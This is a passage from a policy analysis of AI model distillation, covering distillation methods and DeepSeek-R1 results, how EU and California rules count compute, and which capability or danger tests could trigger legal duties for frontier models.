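A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for one token as

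distillation loss = −τ² × Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ divides the raw scores behind both sets of probabilities, so a higher value gives unlikely tokens more influence. Developers can combine this with the ordinary loss for predicting text, using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

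Suppose the next word in a training text is "chocolate". The teacher gives 60% to "chocolate", 30% to "cake" and 10% to "tea", and the student gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The ordinary loss depends only on the student's probability for the correct word, and is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. With τ at 1, the distillation loss is 0.99, and it falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. From this one word, the student learns that "cake" was half as likely as "chocolate", which would take many sentences to learn without a teacher.

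The other method needs only the teacher's answers to a large set of questions. The developer fine-tunes the student on those answers with the ordinary loss. Anyone who can query a closed model can do this. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 804,745 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones. It then fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on this text without using reinforcement learning.

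### What the student saves

The examples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. Fine-tuning Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them for two or three passes takes 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining that model on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to its training compute.

DeepSeek also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

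| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 32B after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 32B distilled from R1 | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA-diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had to find good solutions by trial and error, while the distilled model could imitate solutions that R1 had already found.

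A better reinforcement learning recipe can reverse the result, at least on easier tests. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model. A version trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, while one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. Another version trained with reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, possibly because its practice questions were too easy. The top two scores are so close to the maximum that the 2-point gap between them is weak evidence of how the models would compare on problems as hard as AIME's.

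For very small models, the evidence favours distillation over reinforcement learning alone. In *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a model with 950 million parameters scored 74.0% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on text from larger models, and 57.0% after reinforcement learning alone. But the reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

Busbridge and colleagues studied the first method, matching probabilities, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for a forward pass, their formula for the full cost becomes

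total compute ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The compute behind a distilled model includes the student's training, the teacher's work in producing probabilities, and the teacher's own training. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary pretraining until the student's compute reaches a level that rises with the student's size. Beyond that level, ordinary pretraining does as well or better. When the researchers included the teacher's training, ordinary pretraining was always better for a single student. Distillation therefore saves compute for the student's developer only because someone has already trained the teacher.

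Improving the teacher past a certain point can make the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. The teacher's compute is therefore a poor guide to the student's capability.

### Broad ability or preparation for the test

DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by 28.9% to 9.3% on AIME and by 83.9% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The student lost by 33.8% to 49.9% on GPQA-diamond and by 16.9% to 32.9% on LiveCodeBench. An assessor who used only mathematics tests would have concluded that the student was more capable than GPT-4o. The 32-billion-parameter student led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 57 points on AIME but trailed it by 3 on GPQA-diamond.

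Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, tested this more systematically. They used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write 1.3 million general-purpose examples with reasoning, then trained student models of five sizes on them. The table compares the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters, with its teacher.

| Type of task | Student | Teacher | Gap |
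|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | 90.4% | 95.4% | 5.0 points |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 90.9% | 94.6% | 3.7 points |
| General, open-ended | 74.2% | 84.4% | 10.2 points |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 74.7% | 92.1% | 17.4 points |

If models within 5 points of each other count as comparable, and ignoring sampling error, the student is comparable to its teacher on multiple choice but clearly weaker when it must write its own answer. Guessing explains little of this difference between formats, since correcting for a 25% guessing rate widens the multiple-choice gap in mathematics only to 4.9 points. A ceiling effect probably explains more, because the teacher has little room left above 95%.

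The subject of the training text matters too. When Boizard and colleagues used 300,000 mathematics examples instead, the 14-billion-parameter student rose to 81.3% on open-ended mathematics and fell to 69.2% on open-ended general tasks. A 3-billion-parameter student gained 2 points on mathematics and lost 16 on general tasks. Students trained on short answers to the same problems didn't have this loss, so it seems to come from training on long reasoning examples from one field.

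Two papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Interaction Scaling*, an 8-billion-parameter student solved 23% of 44 tasks unlike those it had trained on, while its teacher solved 45%. The student had learned from only 37 of the teacher's solutions, so this result is closer to a worst case than a typical one. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* found that students also inherited their teachers' weaknesses. A teacher that had overfitted to one task produced a student that was excellent at that task and much worse at others.

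Broader training text can restore much of the ability a student loses when it trains on a narrow set of problems. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) reports that a stronger teacher wasn't enough to preserve a student's other abilities when all its training problems came from GSM8K. Replacing 10% of them with problems from a wider collection let the 8-billion-parameter student beat its original version on all five benchmarks and match its 32-billion-parameter teacher on AIME, where each model had eight attempts per problem.

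Some evidence suggests that distillation can favour breadth. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during pretraining improved students' text prediction by up to 8.9% on unfamiliar kinds of text and up to 4.3% on text like their training data. This is consistent with the other findings if narrowness comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, since pretraining text covers almost everything. A student can also surpass its teacher at the task it practised. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) cites a web-browsing student with 1.7 billion parameters that outperformed a teacher with 235 billion. This result is only weak evidence about general capability, because it covers web browsing alone.

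An assessor can separate broad ability from preparation by giving both models tasks that the student's developer couldn't have prepared for:

change in gap = gap on new tasks − gap on familiar tests

If the student trails the reference model by 3 points on familiar tests and by 4 on new tasks, it is probably about as capable as it looked. If the second gap is 17 points, its scores on the familiar tests overstated its capability. Harder tasks can widen the gaps between models for other reasons, so the assessor should include a third model that scored about the same as the student on the familiar tests but wasn't distilled. If the third model's gap grows just as much, distillation isn't the explanation.

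Making small changes to familiar problems is an easy way to create new tasks. According to *Probing to Refine* (2026), distilled models may solve 5 − 2 = 3 but often fail the reverse, 3 + 2 = 5. *MIND* (2026) found that ordinary distillation often made a 1.5-billion-parameter model worse on slightly different tasks. *Position* (2026) argues that students trained only on final answers can match their teachers on typical problems but fail on problems that are longer, altered or combine familiar steps in new ways. Giving both models the same practice beforehand, as in the experiments on training on the test task, would show whether a gap between them comes from a lack of preparation.

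### Counting the teacher's work

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 400 billion active parameters, which took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, generated 10 trillion tokens for the project. The developer kept the best 2.5 trillion and included them in the 15 trillion. These figures are invented.

| What counts | Student's total | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
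|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| … and writing the text it used | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| … and writing the discarded text | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| … and training the teacher | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to count compute for the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold. They don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The general rule is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a developer trains a model on machine-written text that isn't public, it must count the compute used to generate that text, including any samples it discarded. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, the model that wrote the text.

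The total for the student in the example is therefore 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that the student has high-impact capabilities. But the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. If the developer had published all 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the presumption would no longer apply, even though the student would be the same.

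The rule is also hard to follow when the teacher belongs to someone else. A developer that buys answers from a closed model doesn't know how many active parameters that model has. The guidelines call for estimates accurate to within 30%, and a guess at the parameter count could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

California's SB 53 counts less compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a total that covers training and modifying the model, and doesn't mention training the teacher or generating its text. On the natural reading, the student's total is 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twenty-eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Adding all the compute used to generate the teacher's text would still leave the student far below it. New York's distillation clause, since removed, could have covered such a student because of the model it was distilled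 from, regardless of its own total.

There is a reasonable case for counting the teacher's training compute, since the student couldn't have reached its score with so little training of its own otherwise, but this would add the same amount to every student of that teacher, however capable. DeepSeek's six students would each be counted as using at least the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind R1's base model, although their GPQA-diamond scores range from 33.8% to 65.2%. A model small enough to run on a phone would count as a frontier model in California if its teacher was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

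It makes more sense to count the compute used to write the training text, because the developer used it for this student and it grows with the amount of teaching. But it can be very small relative to its effect on the student. DeepSeek needed about 5,000 chip-hours to create its 800,000 examples. Even at the chips' full 8-bit speed, that is at most 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1% of the compute used to train Qwen2.5 32B. Leaving out the teacher's training compute makes strong students look less capable than they are, while including it makes weak students look more capable than they are. No way of counting compute avoids both errors, so the student's capability has to be tested.

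Regulators would also have trouble checking compute totals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to verify these figures or to rule out that a developer used distillation to avoid a threshold.

According to Ansari's *Beyond Training*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify four techniques that can produce a frontier-level model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of inference compute. The Commission's guidelines address much of the first three because they count the compute used to train any weights that a developer reuses, but they don't count the compute users later need for inference.

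### When a modified model becomes a new one

Under the guidelines, a company that distils into someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

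DeepSeek used at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune Qwen2.5 32B by distillation, far below a third of the model's original training compute, which is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the one-third test, DeepSeek would not have become the provider of a new model, although the distilled model scored 26 points higher on AIME than the reinforcement learning version of the same base. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, similarly describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the compute.

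The test is only indicative, so the European Commission could still find a significant change below the one-third threshold. However, its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed that threshold. If a company exceeds it when modifying a model that already has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

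Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models, using either their capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Compute could serve as a cheaper substitute once experiments had shown how well it predicts changes in behaviour. They leave the threshold as a legal and policy choice. For distillation, comparing behaviour directly is safer, because a fine-tuning run using 0.1% of the original compute can transform a model's reasoning.

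California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The state's later bill, SB 53, instead adds the compute used for modifications to the compute used for the original training.

Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to modify it, costing more than $10 million. SB 1047 would have covered the modified model. The European threshold is 5 × 10²⁵, so the company would not normally become a provider. Under SB 53, the total of 1.9 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model, but the law applies to developers that use or intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves, so its duties probably would not apply to the company.

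### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in July talks, according to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

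People on the two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. Reuters cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

DeepSeek's experiments give some support to each view. The distilled Qwen models show that a developer can add a lot of reasoning ability with very little compute. But DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3's base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to R1's. A Chinese laboratory could therefore build a strong reasoning model without fine-tuning it on a rival's answers, although the base model's pretraining text may have contained some. These January 2025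 results don't show how the six companies trained their 2026 models.

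## Which measures can trigger a legal obligation

Counting compute can't show how capable a distilled model is, so at some point a regulator has to test it. But a score good enough for research may still be a poor basis for a legal duty, because the developer has to know when the duty starts and a court has to be able to check that the regulator applied the rule correctly.

### What a trigger needs

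A measure that triggers a legal obligation should meet six conditions:

1. The developer and the regulator know the result early enough to act on it.
2. Another competent party can repeat the measurement and get the same answer.
3. Nobody can easily push the result up or down.
4. The measurement costs little compared with the duty it triggers.
5. A judge without technical training can understand the result.
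6. The regulator can update the measure as models and methods change.

The two tables below rate six measures against these conditions. In an elicitation-adjusted comparison, the assessor tests both models directly, each in the setup where it performs best.

| Measure | Early enough? | Reproducible? | Hard to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes. A developer can calculate it from its plans. | Mostly. An auditor with the training records can repeat the calculation, but outsiders can't. | Partly. Chips and cloud bills are hard to hide, but distillation lowers the count. |
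| Weighted average | No. The tests need a trained model. | Yes, if the regulator fixes the tests, prompts and token budgets. | Partly. Deliberate failure lowers the score, and leaked questions raise it. |
| IRT index | No. It needs scores from the trained model. | Partly. Another party needs the same data and the same version of the method. | Partly. Odd patterns of answers can expose cheating, but doing evenly worse on everything leaves no pattern. |
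| Principal components | No. The formula needs benchmark scores. | Partly. The weights depend on which models are in the table. | Partly. It has the weaknesses of an average, and faulty results for other models also shift the scale. |
| Pretraining loss | Partly. It is available before post-training, which can add a lot of capability. | Partly. An auditor needs the base model and a shared hidden text. | No. A developer can raise its loss at little commercial cost. |
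| Elicitation-adjusted comparison | No. It needs the finished model and time to find good settings. | Partly. Two skilled teams may find different settings. | Mostly. Careful testers can bring out many hidden abilities, though not all. |

| Measure | Affordable? | Explainable? | Updatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes. The calculation needs only a few figures. | Yes. A court compares one number with another. | Yes, if the law lets the regulator move the threshold in both directions. |
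| Weighted average | Mostly. Exam questions are cheap, but long agent tasks are not. | Yes. Anyone can redo the sum, although the weights need defending. | Partly. Replacing a test breaks the link with older scores. |
| IRT index | Mostly. The regulator can reuse other models' results to place a new one. | Partly. The idea is familiar from school exams, but the fit needs an expert witness. | Yes. New tests can join the scale while old ones hold it in place. |
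| Principal components | Mostly. The calculation is cheap, but the tests cost as much as for an average. | Poorly. The weights reflect how models vary, which has no clear legal meaning. | Partly. Each update changes the scale. |
| Pretraining loss | Yes. The model only has to process one text. | Partly. Prediction error is a simple idea, but its link to capability is not. | Partly. A new text starts a new scale. |
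| Elicitation-adjusted comparison | No. It needs skilled staff and large token budgets. | Yes. Two models attempted the same tasks, and one did about as well as the other. | Yes. The regulator can change the tasks and the reference model. |

Training compute meets the most conditions, but the tables don't include accuracy as a condition. Compute is a poor way to rank models from different developers. For example, it placed Llama 3.1 405B far above DeepSeek-V3. It is therefore better for starting an assessment than for deciding its outcome.

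An IRT index suits the decision better than the other combined scores because it can give the probability that a model is within the margin, and the regulator can add new tests without starting a new scale. A plain average is still useful as a check that a court can follow. If the two methods put a model on different sides of the margin, the evidence is probably too weak to support a heavy legal obligation.

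### Capability tests come late

A developer can measure a model's capability only after training at least part of it. By the time the final scores exist, someone could have stolen the parameters, and the developer's staff may be using the model. A law that requires tests only at release would not cover this internal use. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover it as well as public products.

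The time between a model's completion and its release can also be short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, by CAISI, the US government's testing body, is dated 8 July, 22 days after that model's release. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent institute, published it on 17 July. At that pace, an assessment of GLM-5.3 that began on the day of the announcement would have ended after anyone could download the model. A regulator needs access before the announcement if its findings are to affect the release.

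Early tests can also become outdated. Xu reports in *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved because of much more post-training. A regulator who measured pretraining loss would have recorded no change, and even one who had tested GLM-5.2 thoroughly would have had to test again less than two months after its release.

Developers can forecast capability from smaller models or test a model partway through training. These estimates help with planning, but they are too uncertain to determine whether a law applies. A duty that starts before training must therefore depend on something the developer already knows, such as its planned compute or its own size.

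### A decision at 148 points

Suppose a model scores 148 on a capability index, with a 90% interval from 145 to 151. The reference model scores 150, which the regulator treats as exact. If the regulator allows a margin of 3 points, the first model is comparable if its true capability is at least 147.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the score:

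standard error = 3 ÷ 1.645 = 1.82

distance above the line = (148 − 147) ÷ 1.82 = 0.55 standard errors

If the threshold is 0.55 standard errors below the estimate, the probability that the true value is above the threshold is about 0.71. Whether that is enough to trigger the obligation depends on the standard of proof.

| Probability the regulator must show | Score needed with this standard error | Does a score of 148 meet it? |
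|---|---|---|
| Over 50% ("more likely than not") | Above 147 | Yes |
| 75% | 148.2 | No |
| 95% | 150 | No |

Civil courts commonly use the "more likely than not" standard. American courts sometimes require "clear and convincing" evidence. That standard has no official percentage, but 75% is a plausible reading. The 95% standard matches a conventional non-inferiority test. If the developer had to prove that its model was *not* comparable, it would fail at all three levels, because the probability that the model is not comparable is only 29%.

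If the score stayed at 148, about 50% more independent evidence from testing would raise the probability to 75%, but reaching 95% would take nine times the current amount. The margin matters just as much. At 2 points the probability would be 50%, and at 5 points it would be 95%. So even if a legislature sets a strict standard of proof, the strictness of the law still depends on the margin if the regulator is left to choose it.

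The probability of 0.71 also accounts only for errors that the interval measures. If poor prompts had lowered the model's score by 2 points, the score should have been 150 and the probability 0.95. If leaked questions had raised it by 2 points, the score should have been 146 and the probability 0.29. Uncertainty about the reference score matters less. If that score had an equally wide interval and independent errors, the probability would fall to 0.65.

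### How the US government compares models

CAISI already makes comparisons of this kind, although no legal duty depends on them. It has published evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July. Both use the simplest form of item response theory:

chance of solving a task = logistic(capability − difficulty)

Unlike Epoch AI's index, this version has no slopes, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted the equation to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, two of which were not public. It committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results and gave equal weight to five fields (hacking, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics).

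CAISI reports capability on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The last column below converts the scores into chances of success.

| Model | Score, with 95% interval | Chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

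CAISI calls the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini similar, without setting a margin. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's lead runs from −3 to 105 points. If the lead were 105 points, GPT-5.4 mini's chance of success in the last column would be 35% instead of 43%. Anyone writing a legal test would have to decide whether models that far apart still count as comparable.

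The choice of benchmarks affected the result more than the statistics did. V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but on CAISI's selection it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. A definition of the frontier that allowed a one-year lag would include V4 Pro on either set of benchmarks, while one that allowed six months would include it only on DeepSeek's.

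CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 15 benchmarks and found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, which anyone with enough chips could do. But it used the American models through cloud services, in versions with some safeguards switched off, so an outsider couldn't fully repeat the comparison without the developers' cooperation. This complicates a legal test, because the reference model will often be closed.

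A regulator's independence also affects how far courts and developers trust its results. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His comment doesn't show that the measurements were biased, and independent work on private benchmarks put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind, which is consistent with CAISI's later figure for V4 Pro. But a foreign developer facing a legal duty could reasonably ask for a tester whose minister had no stake in the result.

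The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others expect closer ties to bring it more influence and money. The center still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person with a task.

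### Filters, presumptions and designation

A law can use compute to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide which models to cover. This is much less expensive than testing every model, and it also reduces the number of models wrongly covered. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, 10 of which match the frontier, and a test correctly identifies 95% of those 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Testing all 200 would wrongly flag about nine or ten models, roughly as many as it correctly identified. Using compute to rule out most of the weaker models before testing would prevent most of those errors.

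| | Models tested | Frontier models found | Other models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Compute filter that keeps 40 models, including 9 of the 10 | 40 | 8.6 | 1.6 |

The filter cuts the share of wrongly flagged models from half to about one in six, though it misses one model that matches the frontier. Even 40 tests would strain a small agency. If CAISI spent its whole $10 million on them, it would have $250,000 per model.

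The filter has to be well below California's current threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Bommasani and colleagues' report for California listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025. Alibaba built it on Qwen2.5 32B, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, so California's threshold would have excluded it. A filter at 10²⁴ FLOP would have kept both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but that filter would also have to be lowered as training methods improved.

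Under a rebuttable presumption, the duty applies from the start, and the developer has to show why it shouldn't. This is useful when delay is dangerous or when only the developer has the evidence. But a presumption makes sense only if most of the models it covers are at the frontier. In the example, it would be wrong for 31 of the 40 models above the filter. A law could require tests for models above a low threshold and presume high capability only above a higher one. The Center for Data Innovation calls the burden on harmless models a "compliance tax" and adds that covering too many models makes a regime meant for exceptional cases less targeted.

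A regulator can designate a model as covered even if it falls below every numerical threshold. It can also weigh evidence that no formula includes, such as an incident, a new way of using the model or a sudden rise in users. This flexibility is the main argument for designation and makes it a good complement to a compute filter, which will always miss a few models. But the regulator has to act quickly, publish its reasons and be protected from political pressure. An agency with three leaders in a year and no published findings would struggle to defend a disputed designation in court.

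### Thresholds on the developer

Lawmakers can avoid measuring models by regulating companies above a certain size. Accountants already audit revenue and spending, a company knows both in advance, and small firms can tell that they are exempt. If the law covered all of a large company's models, it would include efficient or distilled ones without anyone having to show that they were as capable as frontier models. California's SB 53 applies its $500 million revenue threshold in addition to a compute threshold, so it doesn't cover all of a large company's models.

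A company threshold also fits duties that concern the organisation, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing computer networks. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a company's practices as a whole, because risk comes from hardware and management as well as from the model.

Revenue is a poor guide to capability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, yet Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would not pass $500 million until 2028. The company's market value had reached about $65 billion by July 2026.

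Spending on AI development would be a better test than revenue, because AI companies often spend heavily before they earn much. It would still miss a company that cheaply distilled a strong model. Lawmakers would also have to add up the spending of related companies, or a developer could move its training runs into a small subsidiary.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer on how to implement SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also describes the law as a way to gather evidence, with companies disclosing how they manage risks and government bodies checking those disclosures. For that purpose, covering a few too many companies does little harm as long as the reporting is light. Such a broad threshold would be hard to justify if it triggered a power to block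 releases.

### Tests of specific dangers

If lawmakers mainly fear cyberattacks or biological weapons, they can test a model's abilities in those areas instead of its general capability. The two kinds of measure can differ a lot, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 show.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | +0.5 |
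| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | +1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | −11.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | −19.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser engine) | 21.4% | 38.1% | −16.7 |

GLM-5.2 is much weaker than the other model at building attacks, although the two look comparable on the science and mathematics tests. Both score near the maximum on those tests, which hides some of the difference between them.

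Tests of dangerous capabilities can also work without a reference model. ExploitBench gives a model a flawed version of the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser and records how far its attack gets, from crashing the program to taking control of it. A law could apply once a model reliably reached a certain stage of the attack. That threshold would stay the same as frontier models improved, and nobody would have to choose a margin between two models.

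The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI used the same benchmark in their joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). If the attacks Kimi K3 can already build are dangerous, trailing those models by 44 points is no reason to exempt it.

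Estimates of how far open-weight models trail in hacking depend on the tests and the models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's hacking index to GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model released four months earlier. UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A fixed level of ability is easier to apply than a lag, because three competent testers may disagree about the lag.

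Each danger needs its own test, and nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't thought of. General capability therefore remains useful as a warning that a model may have abilities no existing test covers. A regulator should also test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, because refusals may not prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, and users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards.

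### Low scores, independent testers and appeals

Once a high score brings legal duties, a developer may want to show customers a high score and the regulator a low one. Its advertising can help to expose this. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Such claims are often too generous to settle whether a legal duty applies, but a regulator could treat them as sufficient reason to investigate. A developer that advertised its model as nearly equal to the best available would then have to explain a poor result in the official test.

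The cheapest arrangement would be for developers to run the first tests, using a fixed protocol and keeping full records. The regulator or an outside auditor could then repeat a sample, including every result near the threshold. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking ones the company has selected. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. That rule would have required a new assessment after the extra post-training that produced GLM-5.3.

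Developers need a way to appeal mistakes in testing. DeepSeek-R1's failed test in the European trial would have been a good reason to appeal if a legal duty had depended on it. An appeal could cover broken test runs, wrong answer keys, calculation errors and failure to follow the protocol. It shouldn't allow challenges to the margin or the choice of benchmarks, which the regulator has to settle before anyone knows the scores. If the dispute involves secret questions, a small panel of experts could examine them without publishing them.

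Retesting also needs a limit. Suppose a model is exactly as capable as the reference model, which scores 150, and a score below 147 would exempt it. With a standard error of 1.82 points, it has a 5% chance of scoring that low on one test. If the developer could take five independent tests and keep the lowest score, the chance would rise to 23%. The regulator should therefore combine a retest with the earlier results, unless it finds that the earlier test was faulty.

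The law must also specify what a developer has to do during an appeal. Reporting and security duties can continue, since a developer that wins will have lost little by complying. The developer should wait to publish the model's parameters, because nobody can recall published copies if the appeal fails. A short deadline for deciding the appeal would keep this delay from becoming a ban in practice.

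### Matching the trigger to the duty

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues advises lawmakers to choose a threshold to fit what a policy is meant to achieve. It mentions disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as separate interventions, and recommends being able to replace a measure as well as change its value. A law that follows this advice can use different triggers for different obligations.

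| Stage | Trigger | Suitable duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, or the developer's AI spending | Notify the regulator, secure the parameters, publish a safety framework |
| Before internal use or release | Compute above a low filter, or a regulator's request | Take capability and danger tests |
| After the capability tests | More likely than not comparable to the frontier | Outside evaluation, incident reports |
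| After the danger tests | Strong evidence of a specified dangerous ability | Stronger safeguards, a delayed or restricted release |
| After a major update | New post-training, tools or evidence | Repeat the relevant tests |

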